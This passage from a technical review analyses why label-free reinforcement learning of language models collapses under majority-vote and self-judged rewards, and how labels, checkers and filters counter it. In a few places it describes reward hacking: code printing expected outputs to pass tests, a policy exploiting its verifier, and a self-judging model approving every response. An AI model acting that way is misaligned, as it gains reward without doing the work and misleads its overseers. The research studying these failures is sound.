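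|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 100% |
| 0.5 or more | None | 100% |

Even a small label share α narrows the range of starting probabilities that lead to the wrong answer. In this example, any share above one sixth is enough to prevent collapse, because the tipping point then lies below 0.40. When α is at least 1/2, the model no longer settles on the wrong answer, so even a model that has collapsed on the question recovers, though this can be very slow. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.001, returning to 1/2 takes t ≈ 1,000 when the whole reward comes from the label, and t ≈ 500,000 when half of it does.

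Larger groups weaken the effect of a small label share, just as they weaken the effect of a KL penalty. With groups of nine samples, the tipping point is 0.47 at α = 0.1 and 0.42 at α = 0.25. Removing the wrong end state still takes a label share of 1/2.

How the program combines the two rewards also matters. If it adds them and then divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, a label share below 1/2 has no effect in this model. For example, with α = 0.25 and a wrong majority, the wrong answer gets a reward of 0.75 and the right one gets 0.25, but after the division the advantages are the same as if the rewards had been 1 and 0. Normalizing the two rewards separately before averaging them avoids this problem.

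### When most questions have no label

Someone who knows the answer to a question will normally use it in full, so α is 1 on the labelled questions and 0 on the others. The labels can then affect the other questions only through shared parameters.

The labels stop the model from settling on the same answer to every question, because that answer would be wrong for most of the labelled questions and training on them would push the model away from it. But the model can still end up answering the labelled questions correctly and giving a single answer to all the others, which earns the full reward on both. To do this, it has to tell the labelled questions from the rest, for example by memorising them. That is easier if there are few of them and training repeats them often.

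Ding's model shows how labels can make this outcome less likely. When chance shifts every answer slightly towards yes, the trained model's own votes amplify the shift, but labels that match the answers it originally favoured make the shift fade. A frozen judge's labels have the same effect.

An unpublished extension of Ding's formula combines the two effects. It keeps λ = 0.1 and a = 0.5, with equal numbers of yes and no labels. The answer the model initially favours is right on 80% of questions, and labelled and unlabelled questions come up equally often.

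| Share of questions with labels | Approximate critical number of questions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 506 |
| 10% | 670 |
| 20% | 960 |
| 30% | 1,550 |
| 50% | 7,000 |

These figures are as rough as those from the earlier extensions of the formula. They suggest that labelling a tenth or a fifth of the questions gives only modest protection. A large unlabelled set would still be far above the critical size.

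### Why the anchor fades

The labelled questions anchor the shared parameters only while the model still gets some of them wrong. If all eight responses to a labelled question are correct, the question produces no update. A model that is right with probability 0.6 produces both correct and incorrect responses in about 98% of groups of eight. At 0.99 this falls to 8%, and at 0.999 to 0.8%.

This matters most when the labelled set is small and fixed while new unlabelled questions keep arriving. In Ding's model, a small shared shift changes the average update by +0.096 times the shift's size on fresh unlabelled questions, but by only −0.0097 times its size on labelled questions already answered correctly 99% of the time. About ten of these labelled questions would be needed to balance one new unlabelled question.

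If drift makes the model fail a labelled question it had learned, groups with both correct and incorrect responses reappear, and training on that question corrects the model again. GRPO's normalization makes this correction strong even if only one response in the group is wrong. The labels therefore counteract drift only when it makes the labelled answers wrong. They are weak again after a complete collapse, when correct responses are too rare to sample.

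Rahman and colleagues measured how soon a very small labelled set stops providing a useful training signal. They trained three models on eight mathematics questions with correct answers and no pseudo-labels, repeating the questions to fill batches of 64. The training reward first came within 1% of its highest value after 302 steps for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 170 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 55 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

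Nearly all the learning came before that point. The two Qwen models gained 29.7 and 32.1 percentage points in accuracy on MATH500 before it, and at most 1.5 points afterwards. The Llama model gained only 10.8 points before its reward levelled off and nothing afterwards. Rahman and colleagues conclude that it was memorising the answers, since its reasoning often did not support them. If a model memorises quickly, a small set of labelled questions would soon stop working as an anchor. A set of 1,000 would last longer, but the same should happen if training repeats the questions enough times.

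### Adding labels without any selection

Experiments with simple mixtures agree with the pessimistic calculation. Wang and colleagues used correct answers as labels for a random 20% of the DAPO questions in each batch and majority-vote answers for the rest. The training curves still collapsed, and average accuracy differed from that of majority voting alone by −0.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, +0.1 for the 4B model and −1.1 for the 8B model.

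The labelled questions still provided plenty of useful gradients, because the runs went through DAPO only twice and the model had not yet learned most of those questions. But four times as many questions had pseudo-labels, and the errors in those had a larger effect on training. The result therefore can't be explained by labelled questions losing their effect as the model learns them.

In the same experiments, adding the unlabelled questions with their pseudo-labels made the results worse than training on the labelled fifth alone. This was true whether Wang and colleagues chose the labelled questions at random or by any of three other rules.

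Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRAPO*, found much the same with a smaller, fixed labelled set. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 labelled mathematics questions and reached an average of 39.4% on six mathematics tests. Adding 3,000 unlabelled questions with a reward for low token entropy raised the average by 0.6 points, while using majority voting instead lowered it by 0.2. Either change could be noise, since the standard deviation was 0.4 points when they repeated their own method three times with the data in a different order.

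The 1,000 labels were still very valuable as training data. The best of four label-free methods reached only 38.3% with 45,000 questions. Training on the labelled set alone is therefore the right baseline for any mixture, because a mixture can beat label-free training without gaining anything from the unlabelled questions.

### Choosing which questions to label

Labels may help more if they go to the questions where they correct the most harmful votes. Wang and colleagues call the problem of choosing these questions RLAVR (reinforcement learning with active verifiable rewards). The program has a fixed number of labels and decides during training which questions to use them on.

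They first tested whether wrong votes cause the collapse by comparing every majority answer with the true answer and ignoring the question if the vote was wrong. Training stayed stable, unlike with ordinary majority voting. In the two-answer model, ignoring wrong votes has the same effect as a label share of 1/2, since a wrong majority produces no update and a right one produces the usual update. The test identifies the cause, but it isn't a practical remedy because it needs the true answer to every question.

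Their measure of a label's value is the corrective advantage gap, or CAG. The program calculates the advantages of all the responses twice, once from the true answer and once from the vote, and takes the distance between the two lists:

$$s=\|A-\tilde A\|_2.$$

In the earlier question about perfect squares, three of eight responses give the correct answer 8, four give 9 and one gives 44. After division by the standard deviation, rewards based on the true answer give the correct responses an advantage of +1.29 and the others −0.77. Rewards based on the vote give +1 to the responses that end in 9 and −1 to the rest. The CAG is 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7 for eight responses. Wang and colleagues prove that a larger CAG lowers the best possible agreement between the two gradients. If the gradients of different responses were unrelated and equally long, the cosine between the two updates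 here would be −0.77, so the vote would push the model mostly against the correct update.

If the vote is right, the CAG is zero, because the label would change nothing. It is also zero if all eight responses give the same wrong answer, because neither the label nor the vote then produces an update. A label therefore helps most while the model still sometimes gives the correct answer. Once the model gives only the same wrong answer, a label no longer helps unless the program gets a correct response from somewhere else.

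Computing the true CAG requires the correct answers, so the researchers at first used it only as an oracle. In an early comparison where every method had the same 20% budget, labels chosen by the oracle largely prevented the collapse, while labels chosen at random, by answer entropy or by response probability did not. Every method labelled only questions with wrong votes, so the choice of which errors to correct made a large difference.

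Their practical method, CARE, predicts these values with two small classifiers. They use information such as the distribution of answers, the response lengths and the model's internal activations. At each step:

1. The first classifier estimates the chance that each majority vote is right. The program trusts the highest-scoring votes, which are 10% of the questions for the 1.7B model and 25% for the larger ones.
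2. The second classifier estimates the CAG of the remaining questions, and the program obtains labels for the 20% of all questions that score highest.
3. The program drops all the other questions from that step.
4. The new labels also serve as training data for the classifiers.

The following averages cover six mathematics tests.

| Training on DAPO | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
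|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority vote only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% labels, chosen by oracle | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20% labels, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All labels | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

CARE did better than the oracle, even though it relies on guesses, mainly because it discards doubtful questions. The oracle runs kept every unlabelled question, including those with wrong votes. With the two larger models, CARE drops 55% of the questions, so labelled questions make up 44% of those it trains on. Much of its stability may come from this higher proportion.

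The differences were larger on the knights-and-knaves logic puzzles. Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 3.6% with majority voting, 6.4% with random labels, 14.7% with the oracle and 21.0% with CARE, which was about the same as its score with all the labels.

The DAPO runs lasted two passes, or about 540 steps, which was long enough for majority voting to fail. In similar runs by He and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed within about 180 to 220 steps. The treated runs may therefore have lasted two or three times as long as an untreated model takes to collapse. This rules out a short delay, but the treated models could still collapse in a longer run.

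CARE also has a weakness that a longer run might expose. As the paper describes it, the program obtains labels only for questions whose votes it classifies as unreliable. The classifiers therefore get no feedback on the votes they classify as reliable, and if the model becomes confidently wrong in a new way, the first classifier receives no labels showing the error. Labelling a small random sample of the questions whose votes were classified as reliable would reveal such errors.

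### Choosing which unlabelled questions to use

If the labelled set is fixed, the program can still choose which pseudo-labels to believe. TraPO, the method of Yang and colleagues, does this by comparing how the model's answers develop over time:

1. On each pass through the data, the program samples eight responses to every question. For a labelled question, it records the share that are correct. For an unlabelled one, it records the share that match the majority.
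2. During a warm-up of several passes, it updates the model on the labelled questions only.
3. It then compares each unlabelled question's history of shares with the average history of the labelled questions, using cosine similarity.
4. It trains on the unlabelled questions in the top 10% by similarity, together with any others above a fixed threshold, and rewards agreement with the majority. The histories of these questions join the average for later comparisons.

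The idea is that if the model is really learning to answer an unlabelled question, its performance on that question should improve in step with its performance on questions whose answers are known. In the experiments, the 10% of unlabelled questions whose histories were most similar to those of the labelled questions had an accuracy over 40 percentage points higher than the 10% whose histories were least similar.

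| Training questions | Six mathematics tests | Three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabelled, best label-free method | 38.3% | 48.4% |
| 1,000 labelled | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 42.6% | 56.1% |
| 4,000 labelled | 43.1% | 56.7% |
| 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 45.6% | 59.7% |
| 45,000 labelled | 45.5% | 57.3% |

The filter accounts for the gain over simple mixing, since removing it lowered the score from 42.6% back to 39.2%. With 4,000 labels, TraPO did about as well as training on all 45,000. Its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC were slightly lower, so the paper's claim that it did better on every test is wrong.

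Why the filter works is less clear. An unlabelled question's history records agreement, not accuracy, so a confident mistake looks like a success. Suppose the average labelled history rises from 30% to 75% over eight passes. If the model gave the same wrong answer to a question every time, the published formula would give that question a similarity to that average of 0.97, far above the threshold of 0.4 or 0.5. The results suggest a much stricter filter, so the program may calculate similarity differently.

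The paper's guarantee has the same gap. Yang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the model's error that falls as the votes become more unanimous. The proof treats the majority answer's share of the votes as an estimate of the probability of the correct answer. In a collapsed model, that share is close to 1 and the probability is close to 0, so the proof's assumption excludes the collapse that the method is meant to prevent.

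The main TraPO results also provide little evidence about collapse. TraPO used a validation set to pick the best checkpoint from every run, so a model that collapsed later could still have a good score in the table. The paper doesn't state how many passes the runs lasted.

A test with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is more informative. Label-free training collapsed within tens of steps, while TraPO kept improving. But TraPO's warm-up in this setting was ten passes over 1,000 labelled questions, which takes at least 156 steps at 64 questions per step. Unlabelled questions did not influence training until the warm-up ended. A fair comparison would count steps from that point, or give the label-free run the same warm-up.

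### Reading reliability from the model's activations

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *GeoMin* that TraPO rejects too many good questions, because a single question's history fluctuates even when the model is learning it. In their test, 81.8% of the pseudo-labels TraPO selected were correct, but it selected only 12.3% of the questions with correct pseudo-labels.

Their method uses the model's activations instead. For each response to a labelled question, it takes the activations at the last token and keeps only their direction. It fits one distribution to the directions of correct responses and another to those of incorrect ones. These distributions overlap at first and separate during training, so the first stage uses only labelled questions. It also triples the advantages on questions where some incorrect response looks more correct than a correct one.

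In the second stage, the program gives each unlabelled question a score, which is high if the majority responses resemble correct responses to labelled questions and the minority responses resemble incorrect ones. The program then divides the scores into a high and a low group and trains on the questions that probably belong to the high group. This selected 88.5% of the questions with correct pseudo-labels, and 89.5% of the selected pseudo-labels were correct.

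Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on difficult mathematics problems and labelled 10% of them. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 42.7% with majority voting alone, 43.2% with simple mixing, 43.8% with TraPO and 47.9% with GeoMin. Training with all the problems labelled gave 46.7%. GeoMin reached 44.2% with 1% of the problems labelled, 46.9% with 5% and 48.4% with 20%.

Most of this gain comes from the labelled questions. Without the second stage, accuracy was 46.2%, which is 1.7 points lower but still close to the accuracy from training on all the labels. The extra weight on confusing questions may explain part of that accuracy. If the fully labelled run didn't use this weighting, GeoMin's lead over full supervision doesn't show that pseudo-labels are as good as correct answers. Skipping the first stage lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, so the program needs to learn what errors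 look like before it can rely on any votes.

The comparison measures how well each method uses its data, not whether the method prevents collapse. Majority voting raised accuracy from 29.5% to 42.7%, so the reported baseline had not collapsed.

In principle, GeoMin's filter could do more than slow the drift, because the program uses the correct answers to the labelled questions to refit the two distributions at every step. If the model began to answer 0 to everything, most of its labelled responses would be wrong, and unlabelled responses that looked like them would get low scores. This only works while the model still makes mistakes on the labelled questions. Once it has memorised their answers, the program gets few new examples of errors, and its estimate of what incorrect responses look like goes out of date.

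TraPO and GeoMin both choose questions by comparing them with one another. TraPO always accepts the top 10%, and GeoMin always searches for a higher-scoring group, even if every majority vote in the batch is wrong. After a collapse, both would probably continue to reward some wrong answers. A filter with a fixed standard, such as a minimum accuracy on fresh labelled questions, could reject all pseudo-labels until the model recovered.

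### Labels on the questions people can check

People can usually label the easier questions, while the ones they can't check are often the hardest. The labelled sets in the main experiments above were mostly random samples, so labelled and unlabelled questions were equally difficult. People can't label a random sample when nobody knows the answers to the hard questions.

Ding's model suggests that easy labels protect hard questions poorly. Suppose the unlabelled questions are nearly undecided, with a favoured answer that starts at 0.52. The critical number of questions is then only about 115. If 20% of the questions have labels and the model already answers those correctly 90% of the time, the number rises to about 160. The hard questions settle slowly, and the easy ones have little left to correct. (This is also an unpublished calculation.)

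The calculation leaves out skills that carry over from one kind of question to another, which can be substantial. After training on eight labelled mathematics questions, the Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B model of Rahman and colleagues gained 10.5 percentage points on a set of hard science questions, and the Llama model gained 3.9. However, these runs had no pseudo-labels counteracting the effect of the labels. They show that training on labels can improve answers to unlabelled questions, which is easier than keeping a self-assigned reward accurate on those questions.

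In a closer test, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 labelled mathematics questions and 1,000 pseudo-labelled questions from other subjects.

| Reward on the unlabelled questions | Six mathematics tests | Three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 35.2% | 45.8% |
| Self-certainty | 38.6% | 51.9% |
| Majority vote, filtered by TraPO | 41.0% | 56.9% |
| Correct answers | 41.9% | 57.8% |

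Training on 1,000 mathematics labels alone had given 39.4% and 52.1%. Adding unfiltered majority voting on the other subjects therefore made the model worse in both areas, despite the mathematics labels. With the filter, the unlabelled questions improved results in both areas, almost as much as having correct answers for all 2,000 questions. Labels in one subject can help a program choose pseudo-labels in another, at least over a run of this kind.

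The benefit depends on how much the model learns from the labels. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 21.1% on the three tests outside mathematics before training, 18.5% after training with TraPO, and 17.5% after training with unfiltered voting. Even training with correct answers for all the questions gave only 19.3%. Yang and colleagues recommend TraPO mainly for models that already improve when trained on the labelled data.

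This test changes the subject of the questions but not their difficulty, and difficulty matters for both filters. If TraPO's labels were all on easy questions, their average history would rise early and then level off. A hard question that the model learns late would have a different history, so TraPO would tend to select unlabelled questions that are also easy. GeoMin would need incorrect answers to hard questions to resemble incorrect answers to easy ones, but a plausible but flawed argument in a difficult problem may look different from a careless slip in a simple one.

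An experiment on DAPO could test this, because it has answers to the hard questions that can be hidden during training. Researchers could label only the third of the questions that are easiest for the model and use majority voting on the rest. They would compare this with the easy labels alone, with majority voting alone and with the same number of labels spread across all difficulties. Accuracy on the hidden answers would show whether the easy labels keep the votes on hard questions reliable. The run should last several times as long as majority voting takes to fail. It should also continue well after the model has learned the easy questions, because their effect on the shared parameters weakens then.

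## Automatic checkers and verified data

People can label a question only if they can find its answer, but an automatic checker can sometimes test an answer that nobody could have supplied. It can therefore give correct rewards on questions without labels, including hard ones. For example, an integral may be hard to find, but checking a proposed one against the original function at a few points is quick. He et al. give this example, along with running programs on tests and verifying formal proofs by computer.

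### A verdict that does not move

In the two-answer model, a perfect checker has the same effect as a known answer to every question, so the only stable end state is the correct answer. The checker removes the push towards a wrong majority, whereas a KL penalty or an entropy bonus only opposes it.

The checker can make mistakes, provided they are random. Suppose it passes a correct answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. An unpublished calculation gives

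$$\frac{dz}{dt}=p(1-p)(a-b).$$

A checker that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones slows learning to 60% of its usual speed but does not change its end result. Training favours the wrong answer only if the checker passes wrong answers more often than correct ones. Rad and colleagues proved a similar result for noisy checkers in general.

Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. For example, a program might pass its tests by printing the expected outputs without solving the problem. Training can make such programs more common, so a checker that never changes can still become less accurate on the responses it receives. If the trick works on many problems, each success pushes the model further toward using it.

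Even with a perfect checker, a model can learn only from the successes it samples. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining (2026)* describes such training as raising the average probability of solving a random training problem. A collapsed model samples so few successes that its recovery can still be very slow.

### When a model does the checking

Freezing a reward model does not prevent collapse if the model makes mistakes. *Beyond Binary (2026)* compared rewards for writing programs over several rounds of revision. With a fixed reward model, the share of programs that passed their tests collapsed after about 190 steps, while two methods that based rewards on running the programs remained stable. The reward model had to predict whether a program would work, and its predictions were unreliable for programs unlike those it was trained on.

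The problem is worse when the trained model also acts as the checker. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions such as length limits and forbidden words. They turned each instruction into a checklist, and the reward was the share of items that a language model judged the response to have met. Fixed rules can also check these instructions, so the researchers could measure true accuracy.

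| Source of the reward | Training steps | Accuracy on instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.9% |
| Fixed rules | 500 | 88.9% |
| Larger language model, not trained | 500 | 85.0% |
| Copy of the initial model | 200 | 73.8% |
| The model itself, trained in both roles | 400 | 55.1% |

In the last row, the model could raise its reward by writing better responses or by judging them more leniently. Dash and colleagues use the term always-yes collapse for the case where the model approves every response. Every response then earns the full reward and the updates stop, as they do after a unanimous vote.

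They then added training on verdicts with known labels, training on the model's own confident verdicts, and a penalty for approving items in failed responses. Accuracy reached 77.0%, but these runs lasted only 100 steps, a quarter as long as the run whose accuracy fell to 55.1%. The additions may therefore only have delayed the collapse.

### The Countdown experiment

He and colleagues tested self-checking on Countdown puzzles, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 3, 8 and 25 and the target 49, one solution is 3 × 8 + 25. Finding a solution takes some search, but checking one only requires evaluating the expression and confirming that it uses each number once.

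They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. They compared three rewards:

- In self-verification, the model wrote an expression and then answered a second prompt asking whether that expression was correct.
- The entropy reward was the average log-probability of the response's tokens.
- The oracle reward came from a short program that evaluated the expression.

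The program supplied the training reward only in the oracle runs. In the self-verification runs, it measured true accuracy without influencing training. The paper's description of the experiment is ambiguous on this point, because it mentions the program in connection with computing rewards in general. But the paper also calls the self-verification verdict the "proxy reward used during training" and reports how often it agreed with the truth. If the program had supplied that reward, agreement would have been perfect throughout.

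Self-verification gave higher test accuracy than the entropy reward for both models. The share of verdicts that agreed with the program fell around step 200, which He et al. attribute to the policy trying to exploit the verifier. That share then recovered and settled above 50%, while the true reward kept rising.

The recovery in agreement is weak evidence that the verdicts were good. If 55% of the expressions are correct, a model that approves everything agrees with the truth 55% of the time but provides no training signal. If instead 30% are correct, and the model approves 90% of those and 60% of the others, agreement is again 55%, but correct expressions earn a higher average reward. The continued rise in the true reward is better evidence, because learning would have stopped if the model had approved everything.

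Self-verification also depended on the wording of the verification prompt. One prompt was a short list of four checks. The other told the model to act as a strict verifier, not to look for its own solution, and to reject anything that was not a valid expression. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned only with the stricter prompt. The instruction-trained version, which started above the base model's final accuracy, learned with both prompts, improving from just over 60% to more than 80%.

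He et al. classify self-verification as an external reward and present the experiment as support for external checking. But the verdicts came from a model whose reliability depended on its training and on the prompt's wording. Only the oracle run used a true checker. The experiment also has no majority-vote run, so it doesn't show whether self-verification outlasts the most common label-free reward.

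### Filtering tasks that a model writes for itself

A checker can also decide which tasks the model trains on. This matters in self-play, where one model both writes and solves the tasks. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) argues that filtering the tasks affects stability more than the choice of reward does.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base in both roles, using a different prompt for each. As the task-writer, it produced a Python program and an input. As the solver, it predicted what the program would print. The experiment varied three things:

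- The filter ran each program twice and accepted it only if it worked and printed the same output both times. Without the filter, any readable task could enter the training pool.
- The solver's reward was either 1 for matching the program's real output or the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed with the solver's own.
- The task-writer earned more when the solver failed. The correct answer for this purpose was either the program's real output or the output that the task-writer had claimed.

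They repeated the experiment with a small language of arithmetic expressions, in which every valid expression has exactly one whole-number value. The next table gives the final accuracies.

| Task-writer's reference | Solver's reward | Filter | Python programs | Arithmetic expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 14% | 53% |
| Real output | Real output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
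| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Claimed output | Real output | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

With the filter, even the agreement reward produced large gains on Python programs, but without it accuracy fell almost to zero under every reward. All these runs used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which did not prevent the collapse.

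Rewarding the solver for correct outputs failed in Python because some programs had no single correct output. The task-writer produced programs whose output depended on random ordering or on how the computer displayed decimals, so the solver could not predict it. Rewarding the solver for matching one particular run taught it nothing useful.

When each arithmetic expression had a definite value, rewarding the real output kept accuracy near its starting level without the filter, while rewarding agreement did not. This limits the claim that no reward is sufficient without a filter. Pu and colleagues argue that the language itself acts as a filter here. It is more precise to say that a correct reward prevents this collapse when the questions have definite answers, and that the filter ensures they do in Python. With 150 test expressions, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error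 of nearly 6 percentage points, so the fall to 18% is clear but the gains of 7 to 10 points with the filter are uncertain.

The filter never checks the solver's answers, so it is less obvious why it stabilises the agreement reward. It probably helps because correct solutions reach the same answer when a program has a definite output. But the filter also reduces the number of new tasks, which may itself help because label-free training is more stable on few questions. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the tasks the model wrote entered the pool. Progress slowed after about 160 steps and stopped after about 440, as the model ran out of useful tasks. An unfiltered run with tasks discarded at random to keep the pool equally small would distinguish between the two explanations.

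The filtered runs lasted up to 700 steps, while the unfiltered agreement runs collapsed within about 200, so a short delay can't explain the difference. But the filter does not remove the collapsed state, because unanimous answers still produce no update, even on a perfectly clear program.

### A correct task-writer can speed up collapse

Without the filter, the Python solver that learned from agreement collapsed faster when the task-writer used real outputs than when it used its own claims. Pu et al. call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that real outputs led the task-writer to produce clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver could quickly reach a false consensus.

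The reward formula suggests another explanation. The task-writer's reward is 1 minus the solver's true accuracy, so it is highest for programs the solver always gets wrong. Voting does the most harm on these programs. A task-writer that relies on its own claimed outputs selects them less accurately, because its claims may also be wrong.

Accuracy ended near zero in both cases, so the choice of task-writer affected only how fast accuracy collapsed. This result may depend on the kind of task, because with arithmetic expressions the solver ended at 38% when the task-writer used real outputs and at 18% when it used claimed ones.

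### How strict the filter has to be

Pu and colleagues then weakened the filter gradually. They still admitted each failing task with probability ε, the leak rate, so ε = 0 is the strict filter and ε = 1 is no filter. All these runs used agreement for the solver's reward and claimed outputs for the task-writer's.

At ε = 0.05, the solver's reward during training already exceeded its true accuracy by 0.44, compared with 0.16 under the strict filter. Accuracy on separate Python output questions fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. It was still 65.1% at ε = 0.20 but only 0.4% at ε = 0.40. This sudden drop suggests that the leak moved the starting model into the basin of collapse, although the paper reports only one result for each leak rate.

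Pu and colleagues place the threshold for a broader set of tests at ε = 0.70, where accuracy first falls below its starting level. But most of the loss occurs at much lower ε. Training with the strict filter raised average accuracy from 31.3% to 61.9%, while training at ε = 0.40 raised it only to 32.9%. At ε = 0.70, accuracy was about one percentage point below the starting level.

These thresholds may not carry over to other systems, because ε is the fraction of bad tasks that pass the filter, not the share of bad tasks in the pool. If half of the proposed tasks are bad, an ε of 0.05 makes about 5% of the admitted tasks bad. If 90% are bad, the same ε makes 31% of the admitted tasks bad. If the task-writer gets worse during training, the share of bad tasks admitted therefore rises even if ε stays fixed.

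Another run used the strict filter for 150 steps and then switched to a leak rate of 0.05. By step 500, its accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for the run that kept the strict filter. The run that leaked at 0.05 from the start ended near 67%. Either relaxing the filter late does more harm than starting with a relaxed one, or results vary considerably between runs.

### How much real data retraining needs

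In related theoretical work, researchers study how much real data a model needs when it is repeatedly retrained on its own outputs. They call the resulting loss of quality or variety "model collapse". The setups they study usually have no reward. The model learns to imitate its training data, generates new data and then trains on that.

In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) prove that a simple model collapses without real data. If you repeatedly fit a normal distribution to samples from the previous fit, its spread shrinks to zero. Drawing more samples per round delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. The expected standard deviation halves after about 275 rounds with 100 samples per round, and after about 2,800 rounds with 1,000.

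Real data can change the end state. Suppose each round uses s generated examples for every real one. Bertrand and colleagues prove that retraining returns to the best available model if

$$s\left(1+\frac{L\delta}{m}\right)<\frac12.$$

Here δ is the distance between the best available model and the real data distribution. The constant m measures how sharply the likelihood peaks at the best model, and L measures how much the curvature of the log-likelihood can vary between similar examples. If the model can match the data perfectly, δ is zero and more than two-thirds of the examples must be real. If Lδ/m is 0.5, more than three-quarters must be real.

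The theorem assumes unlimited samples and a starting model already close to the best one. With limited samples and a further assumption about sampling error, the model stays near the best one but may not reach it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, when a normal distribution is fitted with unlimited samples, each round multiplies an error in the mean by s/(1 + s), which is below 1 as long as there is some real data. In experiments with image generators, training only on generated images always made the generators worse. One generator stayed stable on small photographs of objects with equal amounts of real and generated data, but on faces it needed more than two real images for every generated one.

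### Keeping old data or replacing it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable? (2024)* studies training in which each round keeps all earlier data, including the original real data, instead of replacing it. The share of real data then falls towards zero, but the error need not grow without limit.

Estimating the mean of a normal distribution again shows why. Suppose the error variance is 1 after the first fit, on real data. If each round replaces the data, every new sample adds another 1, so the variance is 10 after ten fits. If the data accumulate, the new sample in round k is only 1/k of the total and adds 1/k² to the variance. The variance is then 1.55 after ten fits and never exceeds π²/6 ≈ 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse (2024)* extends this limit to a wide range of statistical models.

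Researchers have disagreed about whether accumulating data prevents collapse or only delays it. Martínez and colleagues concluded from earlier experiments that it only slows the decline, while *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* argues that it avoids collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse (2025)* supports the claim that accumulation avoids collapse for sufficiently well-behaved models, but also proves that some models collapse severely even when data accumulate. *Position (2025)* points out that stability under accumulation is compatible with Bertrand and colleagues' theorem, which did not show that stability requires a fixed share of real data.

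*Strong Model Collapse (2024)* reaches a more pessimistic result for regression. If a constant share of the training data comes from a distribution that differs from the real one, the harm remains however large the dataset becomes. The harm is generally greater for larger models when the two distributions differ substantially.

Much of the disagreement comes from different standards of success. Suppose one-tenth of the data has a mean that is wrong by 1. The combined average is then wrong by 0.1, however much data is collected in the same proportions. That counts as collapse if the standard is to match what real data alone would achieve, but not if the standard is only that the error doesn't keep growing.

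### Filtering with an imperfect verifier

Filtering can sometimes replace fresh real data. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies linear regression in which only the first round uses real data. In later rounds, a verifier accepts generated examples that are close enough to its own estimate, and the model retrains on those.

They prove that the model's estimate eventually converges to the verifier's, which they call its "knowledge center". For example, if the verifier's estimate is wrong by 0.3, the model's error falls to 0.3 if it starts at 1 and rises to 0.3 if it starts at 0.1. A stricter filter changes how fast the model converges, but not the estimate it converges to. The proof assumes a convenient arrangement of the inputs and a verifier whose range of acceptable estimates includes the true value.

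In an experiment with handwritten digits, an image generator started with 500 real images and retrained for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. Its images improved until they looked comparable to those from a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without the filter, they degraded badly. Yi and colleagues predict that such gains will level off or reverse unless the verifier that does the filtering is unbiased, which matches the effect of a frozen judge.

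### Why retraining is only a partial guide

These theorems describe imitation, which on average keeps the proportions of different answers the same. The model drifts because the number of samples is limited. A majority-vote reward, by contrast, raises the probability of the most common answer, so it takes more real data to keep a wrong answer from dominating.

An unpublished calculation shows the difference. Suppose that in each round, a share h of the training examples for a question give the correct answer and the model imitates the whole mixture. If the remaining examples are ordinary samples from the model, each round multiplies the probability of a wrong answer by 1 − h, so any positive share eventually leads to the correct answer. If each remaining example is instead the majority answer among three samples, the probability of a correct answer changes from p to

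$$h+(1-h)(3p^2-2p^3).$$

The wrong end state now disappears only if h is above 1/9. With h = 0.05, a model that starts below p = 0.44 settles at p = 0.06. As the vote gets larger, the required h rises toward 1/2.

The calculation also assumes that correct examples are available for the question itself. Like the retraining theorems, it leaves out the link between questions, which drives collapse in Ding's model. In those theorems, generating more examples reduces sampling noise. Self-reward training differs, because adding unlabelled questions can make collapse more likely.

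### Verified rewards can also rise and collapse

A true checker does not guarantee stable training. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Jianzhe Lin, 2026) reports a collapse in models trained on competitive programming, with rewards from a program that graded their code. The training used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. In one run, the share of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved on a single attempt rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200.

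That long run used only one random seed, but Lin found the same pattern in repeated chains of ten 20-step runs, including chains with 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the model. Neither a KL-style penalty nor a penalty on changes to important parameters prevented the collapse. A single run with another model, Gemma-3-4B, peaked at 32.8% and ended at 0%.

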